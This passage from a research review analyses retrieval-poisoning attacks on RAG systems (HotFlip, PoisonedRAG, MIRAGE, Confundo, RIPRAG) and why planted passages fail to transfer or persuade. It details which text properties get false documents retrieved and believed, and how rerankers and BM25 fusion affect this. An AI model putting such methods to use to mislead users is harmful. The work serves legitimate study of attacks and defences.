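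### What transfer tests on text add

Li and colleagues offer two untested explanations for why their HotFlip passages failed on other encoders. They speculate that the attack relies heavily on the gradient of the encoder it was made for, and they consider differences between the encoders' token embeddings a likely reason.

Different vocabularies cannot explain every failure, because HotFlip passages also failed to transfer between Contriever and Contriever-ms, which share a vocabulary. Li and colleagues' results don't show whether those two models disagreed from the first replacement or only after the text had become gibberish.

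Ben-Tov and Sharif had more success with related encoders. GASLITE passages transferred to some extent between Contriever and Contriever-ms, between two encoders built on MPNet, and between E5 and Arctic, which is based on E5. Transfer between unrelated encoders was generally weak. Gradient alignment would explain this difference, because related encoders start from the same parameters and are likely to respond similarly to edits.

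The result for the two Contrievers and the HotFlip result came from different tests, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. GASLITE transferred best when the attacker targeted a single query or a single subject such as Harry Potter. It transferred worse with a wide range of unseen queries, the kind Li and colleagues used. GASLITE also averages its gradients over many nearby texts. In the image experiments, smoother surrogates produced attacks that transferred better, so the averaging may also have helped GASLITE transfer. Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that averaging improves the attack on the encoder that supplies the gradients, but they did not test its effect on transfer.

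*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* reports another pattern from the image research. Attacks allowed to depart further from the original text worked better on other classifiers. Demontis and colleagues likewise designed their attacks to fool the surrogate by as wide a margin as possible, so that the attacks could lose some of their effect on the target and still succeed. But a wide margin isn't enough. HotFlip can replace every word of a passage and raise the score for 5,000 steps, yet its passages still failed on other encoders.

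The transfer tests in both retrieval studies measured whether finished passages worked on another encoder. They did not compare the effects of individual edits, so they provide only indirect evidence for gradient alignment.

### Long vectors

Some attacks succeed on the surrogate by making the passage's embedding unusually long, and this advantage may not carry over. In Li and colleagues' attack on ArguAna, the planted passages had an average length of 8.51 on Contriever, against 1.69 for ordinary ones. With a query of length 1, the dot product is the passage's length times its cosine with the query, so two passages of these lengths could score as follows:

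| Passage | Length | Cosine with the query | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 8.51 | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| Ordinary, highly relevant | 1.69 | 0.9 | 1.52 |

The planted passage has a higher dot product with the query than the competing passage, although its vector is almost at right angles to the query's. Its cosine similarity is only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the competing passage. The vector lengths are real averages, but the cosines are invented for illustration.

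On Dragon+, the average embedding lengths were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for ordinary ones. To outrank an ordinary passage whose embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the query's, a planted passage would need a cosine of at least 0.83, compared with 0.18 on Contriever. An attacker therefore has to match the query's meaning much more closely on Dragon+. Li and colleagues suspect this is why Dragon+ is more robust, but they leave the question to future work.

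Ben-Tov and Sharif came closer to testing the role of length. On Contriever-ms, their ordinary attack with ten passages reached the top ten for nearly all queries about a chosen subject. They then filtered out every passage whose embedding was longer than that of any ordinary passage, and changed the attack to penalise length. The adapted attack reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries. When they varied the penalty, success fell sharply once the embeddings' length dropped to that of the longest ordinary ones. But dot-product scoring does not always make an encoder this easy to exploit. The attack found very long embeddings on Contriever but not on one of the MPNet encoders, and Ben-Tov and Sharif do not know why.

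None of these experiments measured how embedding length affects transfer, so the link is an inference. A planted passage's embedding is long on Contriever because of Contriever's parameters. Another encoder's embedding of the same text may well have an ordinary length. If that length were 1.69 and the cosine with the query stayed at 0.2, the passage would score 0.34, far below the relevant passage's 1.52. If the target uses cosine similarity, extra length would not raise the score at all.

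This could explain only part of why passages that did so well on Contriever failed everywhere else. All seven encoders in Li and colleagues' transfer test used the dot product, so a switch to cosine similarity didn't cause the failures. Passages optimised on Dragon+ also failed to transfer, although the ArguAna attack had lengthened embeddings only slightly on that encoder. Some of GASLITE's transfers were between related encoders with different similarity measures, such as E5 (cosine similarity) and Arctic (dot product). Measuring the length and direction of the planted passages' embeddings on the target would show how much each property contributes to the drop in attack success.

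### What a surrogate encoder leaves out

Even an exact copy of the target's encoder would not reproduce the rest of the search system. The gradient measures only how an edit changes the similarity between one passage and a query, but a real system may apply several other steps before a passage reaches the language model.

Many systems first split documents into chunks. If the split falls inside the planted passage, the optimised words may end up in one chunk and the false claim in another, so the system may retrieve a harmless chunk. If the passage is shorter than a chunk, the system may embed it with neighbouring text that the attacker did not include in the optimisation. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test on Open WebUI, where the attacker knew the encoder, the program often merged the planted passages with text from the novels but still retrieved at least one of them for most questions. Chunking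 is therefore not a reliable defence, at least against an attacker who knows the encoder.

Other systems combine a dense retriever with a word-matching one such as BM25. The encoder's gradient contains no information about the BM25 score, and Zhong and colleagues' Contriever passages never reached BM25's top 20. A common way to merge the two ranked lists, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) for each list that includes it and adds these scores. A planted passage that comes first in the dense list but is missing from the BM25 list scores 1/61, or about 0.0164. An ordinary passage in 50th place on both lists scores 2/110, or about 0.0182, and ranks higher. Any passage in the top 61 of both lists beats the planted one.

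This arithmetic assumes that both lists have equal weight and are long enough to include those ordinary passages. If the dense list had more weight, the planted passage could still come first. An attacker who knows the query could also copy its words into the passage, which requires no gradient and would raise the passage's BM25 score and often its encoder score too. Xi and colleagues tested their RIPRAG attack on a mixed pipeline, so the effect of such a design can be measured as well as calculated.

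A reranker adds another model that the attacker has not optimised for. Many rerankers process the query and the passage together instead of comparing separate embeddings, so they can respond quite differently to a string that merely has a similar embedding to the query. Suppose a planted passage reaches the retriever's top 100 for 40% of queries, and the reranker selects it for the prompt in a quarter of those cases. The passage then reaches the language model for 10% of queries, while a test on the encoder alone would give 40%. An attacker could add a surrogate for the reranker and optimise against both models, much as Joint-GCG does with a retriever and a language model, but the second surrogate could mislead in the same ways as the first.

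## Why damaged text fails even when it is retrieved

A planted passage that gets past the retriever and any reranker still has to change the language model's answer. The model reads it alongside legitimate passages, and text whose words were chosen by a gradient search may no longer clearly support any answer. Unconvincing text can explain only failures that happen after retrieval, not the near-zero transfer rates in the HotFlip grids, because those tests checked only which passages were retrieved.

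### Three meanings of credibility

When researchers say that a passage lacks credibility, they may mean that its grammar is broken, that it no longer makes the intended claim, or that the model generating the answer treats it as unreliable. In all three cases the system answers correctly despite the planted passage, so researchers need further tests to tell the cases apart.

A passage with broken grammar still contains the false claim, but the claim is hard to follow. Perplexity roughly measures the damage. If broken grammar is the obstacle, rewriting the passage in normal English without changing its meaning should make the attack more successful.

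Replacing tokens can also remove a name, a number or the word "not", so that the passage no longer makes the original claim. A faithful rewrite of the damaged passage would not restore the claim, and the passage would fail even if it were the only one in the prompt. An experimenter can check for this by asking someone who has not seen the original what the passage says. In attacks on fact-checkers, which reword a false claim to get it accepted, a changed claim makes the attack look more successful. *AtomEval* (2026) warns that counting such rewordings as successes inflates the attack success rate. For example, if a bridge opened in 1930 and the attacker rewords the false claim "the bridge opened in 1950" as "the bridge was open in 1950", a fact-checker is right to accept the new version.

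Distrust means that the claim is clear but the reader gives it little weight, perhaps because of its style or source. A language model would then repeat the claim if it saw only that passage, but not if other passages contradicted it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures this kind of weight with numerical estimates. A model receives estimates from four sources and gives one of its own, while the experimenters vary how one source presents its message. The index is

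(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (that source's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the source's value is 100, the others average 60 and the model's answer is 70, the index is 0.25. Comparing the index for clean and damaged versions of the same message would show how much the damage reduces the message's influence.

These problems overlap, since broken grammar can itself cause distrust.

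### The MIRAGE experiments

Chen and colleagues, who developed the MIRAGE attack, provide the most detailed comparison of readable and gradient-made passages. MIRAGE uses no gradients. A language model writes a false version of a genuine document in the same style, invents questions that six kinds of user might ask, from novice to expert, and works some of them into the text. It then revises the false version over several rounds, using a surrogate retriever to score each draft's similarity to the questions and a surrogate language model to test how often the draft misleads.

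The tests used three collections: 40,100 biomedical documents (BioASQ), 2,110 financial documents (FinQA) and 3,110 documents about events in the United States (TiEBe). The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each collection. In each trial, they added one false document, asked a real question from the dataset and then removed the false document. The genuine document stayed in the collection throughout. The retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, passed its top five results to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answer.

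A judge model, GPT-5 mini, counted an attack as successful if the answer was wrong and reflected the planted document. Its judgments on TiEBe agreed closely with human judgments. The attacker falsified a single fact in one version of the task and many facts in a single document in the other, where the document had to cause a wrong answer no matter which of those facts the question was about.

The researchers compared MIRAGE with six other attacks. Two were the HotFlip attack of Zhong and colleagues and the version of PoisonedRAG that puts likely questions in front of a readable false text. The prompt injection attack plants an explicit instruction to give the false answer. In PARADOX, a language model works out why the genuine document ranks well and writes a false one with the same qualities. They used GCG here to find a string of tokens that produces the false answer. DIGA evolves a text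 through random changes. The table shows the results on BioASQ when the attacker falsified many facts.

| Attack | Retrieved in the top five | Success once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| Prompt injection | 33.8% | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 32.2% | 26.4% | 8.5% |
| HotFlip | 48.9% | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| PARADOX | 13.3% | 45.1% | 6.0% |
| DIGA | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
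| GCG | 0% | undefined | 0% |

Like the MIRAGE figures given earlier, the published success rates cover only trials in which the document was retrieved. The percentages confirm this, since HotFlip's 14.93% matches 73 of 489 such trials and MIRAGE's 46.77% matches 188 of 402.

The retriever returned HotFlip's documents in 87 more trials than MIRAGE's, but HotFlip's documents changed 115 fewer answers. HotFlip's whole disadvantage in this test therefore arose after retrieval.

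### Why HotFlip's documents were retrieved so often

A retrieval rate of 48.9% is surprising for an attack that almost never transferred in earlier tests. Chen and colleagues did use a surrogate, running HotFlip on the open encoder bge-m3 and testing the results on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but the conditions were much easier than in the HotFlip grids.

To compare all the attacks fairly, the researchers gave HotFlip the questions that MIRAGE had generated for the same document. These were close to the real test questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 when many facts were false and 0.82 when only one was. The closest set of questions about another document averaged 0.45 and 0.43, respectively. HotFlip's documents also had far fewer competitors, 40,100 instead of about 2.7 million.

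The starting text probably mattered too. The paper does not state what it was or how many tokens HotFlip replaced. But when the attacker falsified one fact and the retriever returned HotFlip's document, 37.6% of answers adopted the false claim, so many of the documents must still have contained it. They were probably false drafts that HotFlip had partly overwritten, unlike the gibberish passages in the HotFlip grids.

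In MIRAGE's single-fact task, the retriever returned unoptimised false drafts, with no inserted questions or surrogate feedback, for 47.2% or 60.4% of queries, depending on how the language model prepared them. It returned HotFlip's documents for 66.0%. If HotFlip started from similar drafts, the surrogate's gradients added about 6 to 19 percentage points, and most of the retrieval success came from the document's subject.

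### Repairing the text and warning the model

Chen and colleagues tried several defences, two of which help to distinguish the meanings of credibility. The first used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every document after retrieval and before answering. The second added a warning to the prompt about garbled or oddly formatted documents, with an instruction to prefer consistent sources that agree with established facts. The table gives the success rates once the document was retrieved, for single facts on BioASQ.

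| Attack | No defence | Documents paraphrased | Model warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 37.6% | 45.6% | 28.6% |
| Prompt injection | 38.9% | 39.3% | 34.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 56.3% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| PARADOX | 65.0% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| MIRAGE | 78.3% | 74.4% | 73.1% |

Paraphrasing was meant to weaken the attacks, but it made HotFlip's documents 8 points more effective and left the other attacks about the same or slightly weaker. In a separate test, where the model had to choose one document as the basis for its answer, paraphrasing raised the share of trials in which the model chose HotFlip's document from 14.9% to 31.7%. Both results show that damaged language had made HotFlip's documents less effective.

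The repair narrowed HotFlip's gap behind PoisonedRAG from 19 points to 11. Some of the remaining gap may come from claims that HotFlip had destroyed and the paraphrase could not restore. PoisonedRAG's documents also began with likely questions, which may have helped them in other ways. The test does not separate the effects of broken grammar and distrust, because a paraphrase removes both the errors and any suspicion they cause.

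When the model was warned to be careful, HotFlip lost about a quarter of its successes, while no other attack lost more than about a ninth. So the model had been giving damaged documents more weight without the warning.

When asked to pick out adversarial documents, GPT-4o mini caught 86.4% of HotFlip's and flagged no genuine ones. Yet when it received a HotFlip document with an ordinary question, it adopted the false claim in 37.6% of trials. If it could recognise the retrieved documents equally often, then in at least 24% of those trials it followed a document it would have flagged if asked. A model's ability to detect damaged text is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat that text when answering a question.

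### Less damage, smaller losses

The amount of damage varied between datasets. GPT-5 mini ranked all seven attacks' documents from most suspicious-looking (1) to least (7). The next table shows HotFlip's average rank for each dataset, along with its success once retrieved as a share of PoisonedRAG's success.

| Dataset and task | HotFlip's average rank | HotFlip | PoisonedRAG | HotFlip as a share of PoisonedRAG |
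|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, many facts | 2.30 | 14.9% | 26.4% | 57% |
| BioASQ, one fact | 2.31 | 37.6% | 56.3% | 67% |
| TiEBe, one fact | 3.10 | 39.2% | 54.4% | 72% |
| FinQA, many facts | 3.11 | 25.9% | 39.2% | 66% |
| FinQA, one fact | 3.15 | 62.3% | 89.5% | 70% |
| TiEBe, many facts | 4.54 | 11.6% | 12.8% | 91% |

HotFlip fell furthest behind where its text looked most suspicious, and almost caught up where its text looked about as natural as average. TiEBe's documents are the longest, at about 8,300 characters compared with 1,500 for BioASQ, so replacing a fixed number of tokens would damage a smaller share of each document.

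The pattern fits the credibility explanation, but it comes from six combinations that differ in much more than text quality. Documents from the two attacks were also retrieved for different questions, some of which may have been easier to get wrong.

### Fluent text and persuasive text

Comparing MIRAGE directly with HotFlip exaggerates the effect of damage, because HotFlip optimised documents only for retrieval, while MIRAGE also revised them until they misled a surrogate language model. Chen and colleagues added MIRAGE's components one at a time, which shows how much this revision contributed. For single facts on BioASQ, the plainest readable draft changed 51.1% of answers once retrieved. Inserting questions and optimising for retrieval raised this to 61.4%, and feedback from the surrogate language model raised it to 78.3%.

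The plain draft was 13 points above HotFlip, and the full attack was another 27 points higher. On these figures, damage to the text explains about a third of the difference between HotFlip and MIRAGE. Most of the rest comes from MIRAGE's more persuasive writing.

Readable text can also do badly. The grammatical prompt injection documents beat HotFlip's on BioASQ when many facts were false, but did only about as well when one fact was false. On TiEBe, they did worse for single facts, at 27.0% against HotFlip's 39.2%. The explicit command to give a certain answer may have made the model less likely to rely on these documents.

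MIRAGE's persuasive writing also worked on other systems. Documents revised with feedback from the open model gpt-oss-120b succeeded 85.9% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the target combined its dense retriever with BM25 or used a reranker, the share of queries that retrieved the document fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. A surrogate encoder does not model BM25 or reranking, but a relevant document written in ordinary language tends to do well in both.

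The researchers also gave two MIRAGE documents to GPT-5 by including a staged web page among its search results. One page contradicted a Reuters report about a plane crash and cited official bulletins that did not exist. GPT-5 identified the conflict but favoured the false page, suggesting that the differences might reflect early accounts that had since changed. These examples show that detailed false text can prevail over a well-known source, but two chosen cases can't show how often this happens. The researchers did not try garbled versions of the same pages.

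### Confundo and milder damage

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write short false passages. The training rewarded passages that resembled the question, misled a surrogate language model and had low perplexity. It also rewarded passages that still worked after the user reworded the question or the system split the text.

In a comparison of several attacks on one question about Harry Potter, the passage from Joint-GCG, the gradient attack on a retriever and a language model together, had a perplexity of 94.80. A passage from AuthChain, which uses a language model to write text with appeals to authority, had 50.19, and the whole dataset had 23.36. Joint-GCG's text is the least fluent by this measure, yet it consists of ordinary sentences with one stray word at the end, and its claim is clear. In a short passage, one odd word can raise perplexity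 a lot without affecting the meaning.

A more informative test was to remove parts of Confundo's training one at a time. The last two columns show how often the target gave the attacker's answer with each of two language models.

| Version of Confundo | Perplexity | Retrieved | Success, Qwen3-8B | Success, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13.1 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| No reward for fluency | 64.1 | 93% | 77% | 72% |
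| No reward for retrieval | 46.1 | 66% | 53% | 61% |
| No reward for misleading the model | 8.7 | 5% | 9% | 6% |

Without the fluency reward, perplexity was almost five times as high, but the attack kept most of its strength. Part of the loss came from retrieval. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate gives success rates of about 83% and 77% for retrieved passages, compared with 88% for the complete version. These estimates are approximate because some answers matched the attacker's without the passage. For example, the version that the system retrieved for 5% of questions still scored 9% on Qwen3-8B.

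The most fluent version was by far the least successful, so low perplexity doesn't explain why these passages succeed. But the test covers only mild damage. A perplexity of 64 is lower than that of the Joint-GCG passage, which is easy to understand, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat a passage after HotFlip had replaced most of its words.

Hu and colleagues instead attribute the weak results of earlier attacks to chunking, which cuts planted passages in two, and to users phrasing questions in ways the attacker did not expect. If the false claim ends up in a chunk that the system doesn't retrieve, it never reaches the language model, even if every sentence is grammatical.

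Paraphrasing the retrieved text as a defence lowered Confundo's success on Llama3-8B from 88% to 76%. Since paraphrasing usually weakens or barely affects readable attacks, HotFlip's 8-point gain from paraphrasing in the MIRAGE experiments is better evidence that its language was damaged.

Fact-checking shows a similar pattern. According to *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers that search the web are far more robust to character and word edits than older systems, but fluent rewordings cut their accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%.

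### Relevance may matter more than style

Research on ordinary text gives some reason to doubt that style matters much to language models. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) measured how often models gave the answer supported by one paragraph rather than the different answer supported by another, and looked for features that predicted which paragraph won. Embedding similarity between the question and the paragraph correlated strongly with winning for every model except GPT-4. Sharing phrases with the question had a weaker positive correlation, while a standard readability score and the number of different words did not correlate with winning.

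This correlation may not hold for text optimised with HotFlip, even though HotFlip raises the same kind of similarity. In ordinary writing, a paragraph usually resembles a question because it discusses the same subject, but HotFlip can raise the similarity score without adding anything relevant. The study also measured similarity with one encoder, TAS-B. If the gain in similarity doesn't transfer to other encoders, there is little reason to expect it to make a passage more convincing to a language model.

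The readability result is also weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the Flesch-Kincaid score depends only on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Shuffling the words of a sentence leaves the score unchanged. The study therefore shows that sentence complexity did not sway the models, but not whether they can follow broken sentences.

The wording of a claim can also vary in ways unrelated to grammar. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) compared direct statements, repeated statements, paraphrases and indirect evidence while controlling for text length. The MIRAGE comparison has no such control. A MIRAGE document may state its false claim more often or more directly than a HotFlip document, which could raise its success even if both were equally fluent.

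Wang and colleagues provide evidence that text made with gradients can influence a language model. They tested Joint-GCG documents on models not used in the optimisation, including GPT-4o, and concluded that optimising on open models can improve transfer to others. Joint-GCG inserts only 32 tokens and leaves the rest of the document readable, so the false claim stays intact. *SilentRetrieval*, which uses gradients but keeps perplexity low, also got language models to endorse false claims. Text made with gradients can therefore still be believable. The damage to the text depends on how many words the attacker replaces and whether they include the false claim.

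### Do retrievers prefer fluent text?

Garbled text may also hurt an attack earlier, by lowering the passage's retrieval score before any model reads it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) found that retrievers built on pretrained language models overrate documents with low perplexity (more predictable text). This helps explain why earlier studies found that these retrievers favour text written by language models over human text with the same meaning.

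The preference may come from training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested retrievers at different stages. Before training on labelled searches, their preferences varied between datasets. Training on MS MARCO, the collection of web searches, consistently made them favour text written by language models.

This bias is too weak to stop an attack by itself. Contriever-ms had that kind of training, yet in the rerun by Li and colleagues, 50 HotFlip passages optimised with its own gradients still succeeded for more than 95% of queries. The studies of bias compare two coherent texts with the same meaning, where a slight preference can decide which ranks higher. A gradient attack with full access can easily outweigh that preference. On a different encoder, where the passage has lost most of its advantage, the same preference could push it further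 down.

Retrievers also have biases that help an attacker. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared the scores of paired documents and found biases towards short documents, matches near the beginning, literal overlap with the query and repetition. These biases could outweigh the presence of the answer. A passage can therefore rank highly without containing any claim that a language model could use. This is one way an attack's text can be retrieved often but rarely change the answer.

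### How much credibility explains

The BioASQ results give a rough idea of how much damaged text reduces an attack's success. In the test with many false facts, when retrieved, HotFlip's documents changed 14.9% of answers and PoisonedRAG's readable ones changed 26.4%. If HotFlip's retrieved documents had been as effective as PoisonedRAG's, its overall success would have risen from 7.3% to about 12.9%. The size of this gain depends on the high retrieval rate. If the retriever had returned the documents for only 0.5% of queries, the upper limit that Zhong and colleagues found between similar encoders, the same improvement would have raised overall success from 0.07% to 0.13%.

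Credibility therefore matters most when the planted document is already relevant to the question, and hardly at all when the retriever does not return it. The evidence that damaged language reduces an attack's success is fairly good, mainly because paraphrasing did not help any other attack nearly as much as it helped HotFlip. It is much less clear how much of the loss comes from broken grammar, missing claims or distrust. An experimenter could find out by putting the same document into the same prompts before and after HotFlip edits it, and checking whether each edited version still states the claim.

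There is even less evidence about human readers. MIRAGE's suspicion ranks came from a language model, and Confundo measured fluency by perplexity. Neither study measured whether people would believe the planted text. Most users of a RAG system would see only the finished answer anyway, after the language model has turned the damaged passage into clean prose.

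## Separating the two causes: true, surrogate and no gradient compared

Misleading gradients and damaged text are hard to separate as causes of failure, because an attacker who follows a surrogate's gradient also replaces readable words with stray ones. It can help to compare versions of the same passage made with the target's own gradient, a surrogate's gradient, and no gradient. If the target's own gradient works no better than no gradient, a mismatch between models can't be the whole explanation.

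### A passage in two parts

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) built each planted passage from an opening meant to get the passage retrieved and a false text meant to change the answer. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer in advance. GPT-4 writes a false text of about 30 words, and the attacker tests it by giving a language model that text and the question. If the model doesn't produce the wrong answer, GPT-4 writes another text. This took one to three attempts on average.

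On Natural Questions, copies of the bare question took all five places in the search results but changed only 3% of answers. False texts without an opening took 48% of the places and changed 69% of answers. Passages with both parts took 96% of the places and changed 97% of answers.

The no-gradient version uses the question as the opening. The white-box version starts from the question and uses HotFlip to replace its tokens, so that the whole passage becomes more similar to the question as measured by the target's retriever. The false text is unchanged. In one published example, about the release date of the iPhone SE, the edited opening kept a few words of the question, lost "Apple iPhone" and gained several unrelated words. The passage is therefore much more readable than the HotFlip passages of Zhong and colleagues, which contained no readable claim.

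### True gradients against no gradient

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three datasets, planting five passages per question. The retriever, Contriever, passed its top five results to the language model. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Each table cell gives the figure for the no-gradient version first, then the figure for HotFlip with Contriever's own gradients.

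| Dataset | Places in the top five taken by planted passages | Answers changed, average of eight language models | Answers changed when exactly one of the five passages is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96% → 100% | 94.0% → 96.5% | 48% → 40% |
| HotpotQA | 100% → 100% | 96.6% → 96.1% | 54% → 51% |
| MS MARCO | 89% → 94% | 91.1% → 89.3% | 44% → 35% |

The gradient improved retrieval wherever there was room for improvement, but it hardly affected the answers. Across all 24 combinations of dataset and language model, the average attack success rate was about 94% with or without the gradient. The gradient version did better in 11 combinations, worse in 10 and the same in 3, although Zou and colleagues describe it as more effective in most cases. The largest difference was on MS MARCO with LLaMA-2-13B, where success was 91% without the gradient and 74% with it, even though the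 gradient version got more of the planted passages retrieved.

They suspect two reasons for such results. HotFlip slightly changes the meaning of the passage, and the question in the no-gradient version may itself help produce the wrong answer, perhaps by tying the false text to what the user asked. Because HotFlip both adds stray words and removes a clear copy of the question, a drop in success could come from either change.

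The main test is a weak measure of damage because planted passages filled nearly all the places, so the language model had little genuine text to draw on. The last column of the table reports a more informative test, in which the researchers fixed how many of the five passages given to the language model were planted, so differences in retrieval could not affect the result. With one planted passage, the gradient version did worse on all three datasets, by 6.7 percentage points on average. No surrogate was involved, so the loss must come from the wording or from chance. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so a gap of 8 points is a difference of eight questions.

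The pattern was also less regular with more planted passages. On HotpotQA, the gradient version did better by 5 to 13 points when two, three or four of the five passages were planted, but over all 15 combinations of dataset and number of passages, it trailed by 2.5 points.

A test without the separate opening suggests that it matters which part of the text is damaged. On HotpotQA, the planted texts took 99% of the places in both versions, but success fell from 100% without gradients to 71% with them. On Natural Questions, gradients raised the share of places from 48% to 93%, while success fell from 69% to 51%. Retrieval could hardly have risen so much unless HotFlip had edited the false text itself. If so, damaging the claim reduces success far more than damaging the words in front of it, since success on HotpotQA fell by only 5 points with the same language model for passages that included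 the opening.

Gradients helped more when the questions were reworded. The no-gradient opening matches one exact wording, and when GPT-4 paraphrased the questions, the planted passages' share of places on MS MARCO fell from 89% to 70%. The HotFlip passages' share fell less, from 94% to 80%. With the paraphrased questions, the two versions still changed almost the same share of answers, about 86% and 87% on average over the three datasets.

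### HotFlip through a surrogate

The RIPRAG paper by Xi and colleagues (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) adds the missing surrogate version. Its main subject is a different attack, but it also tests both versions of PoisonedRAG on systems whose internals the attacker can't see. The HotFlip version, which the researchers call a "fake white-box" attack, takes its gradients from Contriever, whichever retriever the target uses.

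The experiments used the same three datasets and four language models: GLM4-9B, Qwen3-8B, InternLM2.5-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The target system gives the language model ten passages, only one or three of which are planted, so genuine text usually outnumbers the attacker's.

The target uses one of two retrieval settings. In the naive setting, it searches with Contriever and then reorders the results with the BGE-M3 reranker. According to an earlier version of the paper by Xi and colleagues, Contriever supplies ten times as many candidates as the system will use, so ten final passages require 100 candidates. In the complex setting, the target uses the same reranker but searches with two other encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3's own encoder, and combines their rankings by reciprocal rank fusion.

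The HotFlip version usually did worse than the version without gradients. In the paper's example, Natural Questions with GLM4-9B in the complex setting, HotFlip succeeded for 22% of questions and the plain question for 29%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the surrogate's gradients and the target's retrieval system, and to flaws in grammar or meaning that HotFlip leaves in the document, which make it less credible to the language model. They don't test either explanation separately.

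### The same shortfall with a matching encoder

Their results allow a partial test, because in the naive setting the surrogate and the target's encoder are the same model. If a mismatch between encoders were the main cause of HotFlip's shortfall, the shortfall should largely disappear in that setting.

The table gives attack success rates with one planted passage. Each cell shows the rate for the no-gradient version, then for the HotFlip version, with the difference in percentage points in brackets.

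| Dataset | Language model | Naive setting (Contriever) | Complex setting (other encoders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GLM4 | 35% → 28% (−7) | 29% → 22% (−7) |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3 | 32% → 24% (−8) | 32% → 21% (−11) |
| Natural Questions | InternLM2.5 | 46% → 41% (−5) | 39% → 34% (−5) |
| Natural Questions | DeepSeek | 26% → 19% (−7) | 23% → 17% (−6) |
| HotpotQA | GLM4 | 54% → 51% (−3) | 53% → 49% (−4) |
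| HotpotQA | Qwen3 | 51% → 52% (+1) | 55% → 46% (−9) |
| HotpotQA | InternLM2.5 | 60% → 55% (−5) | 59% → 61% (+2) |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 43% → 46% (+3) | 39% → 44% (+5) |
| MS MARCO | GLM4 | 23% → 20% (−3) | 26% → 18% (−8) |
| MS MARCO | Qwen3 | 25% → 15% (−10) | 22% → 17% (−5) |
| MS MARCO | InternLM2.5 | 35% → 28% (−7) | 41% → 22% (−19) |
| MS MARCO | DeepSeek | 17% → 17% (0) | 15% → 12% (−3) |
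| **Average** | | 37.3% → 33.0% (−4.3) | 36.1% → 30.3% (−5.8) |

The 12 differences add up to −51 points in the naive setting and −70 in the complex one, for average shortfalls of 4.3 and 5.8 points. Nearly three-quarters of the shortfall was therefore already present in the naive setting, where the encoder matched. In the paper's own example, Natural Questions with GLM4-9B, HotFlip trailed by 7 points in both settings.

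Most of the extra 1.6 points in the complex setting come from one combination, InternLM2.5 on MS MARCO, where the shortfall grew from 7 points to 19. Without it, the average shortfall would be 4.6 points in the complex setting and 4.0 in the other.

HotFlip did better in four of the 24 cells, all on HotpotQA, and tied in one. With three planted passages, which were tested only in the naive setting, it trailed by 3.2 points on average but was ahead in three of the 12 cells, including Natural Questions with InternLM2.5 (66% against 60%).

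These results fit better with a problem that also exists when the encoder is known, such as damaged wording or the loss of the original question, than with misaligned encoder gradients as the main cause. PoisonedRAG's test with one planted passage, which used true gradients and held retrieval fixed, showed a loss of similar size, 6.7 points. Paraphrasing HotFlip's documents in the MIRAGE experiments also produced a gain of similar size, 8 points, although those documents were different.

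### The reranker and the missing variances

The naive setting still includes a reranker, which the attacker didn't optimise for. Both versions of the passage probably reach Contriever's top 100 easily, since in PoisonedRAG they took at least 89% of the top five places. The reranker then selects ten of those 100 for the prompt. It may well rank a passage that opens with the user's exact question above one that opens with fragments of it. In that case, the shortfall would come from retrieval, through a mismatch between Contriever and the reranker.

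Xi and colleagues report only final answers, so their results can't distinguish a passage that the reranker discarded from one that reached the language model but didn't change its answer. The comparison between settings limits the role the encoder could have played, but not the reranker's role, because the reranker is the same in both.

Even the encoder may not match perfectly, because Contriever can score passages by dot product or cosine similarity and the paper doesn't specify which one the target used. In PoisonedRAG, switching from dot product to cosine similarity reduced the HotFlip passages' share of places on MS MARCO from 94% to 76%, while the no-gradient passages' share rose from 89% to 93%. A list of 100 candidates should offset most of such a loss, but the scoring method could still matter for some questions.

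The size of the random error is also unknown. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the researchers omit the variances because they found the results highly stable. But if every run uses the same questions, that stability doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of questions. With 100 questions, the number used for PoisonedRAG, a success rate of 35% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Comparing two versions on the same questions reduces the error, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the published averages.

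The 24 cells aren't independent either, because different language models answered questions from the same datasets. HotFlip's shortfall is fairly consistent on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and close to zero on HotpotQA. The 1.6-point difference between the two settings is too small to interpret with confidence.

### A test that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment varies several conditions and tests them in every combination. Here, the experimenter would vary how the opening is made and how the passage gets into the prompt, while keeping the questions and false texts the same.

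The openings would be:

- the question, unchanged;
- the question edited by HotFlip with the target's own gradients;
- the question edited by HotFlip with a surrogate's gradients;
- the question with the same number of tokens replaced at random.

The experimenter would run each passage through the complete system once and record whether it got past the retriever and the reranker. They would then place the passage directly in the prompt, in a fixed position among the same genuine passages. This removes retrieval from the comparison, so any difference between openings must come from their effect on the language model.

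The following figures are invented.

| Opening | Reaches the prompt | Changes the answer when placed there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged question | 80% | 50% | 40.0% |
| Target's gradients | 90% | 44% | 39.6% |
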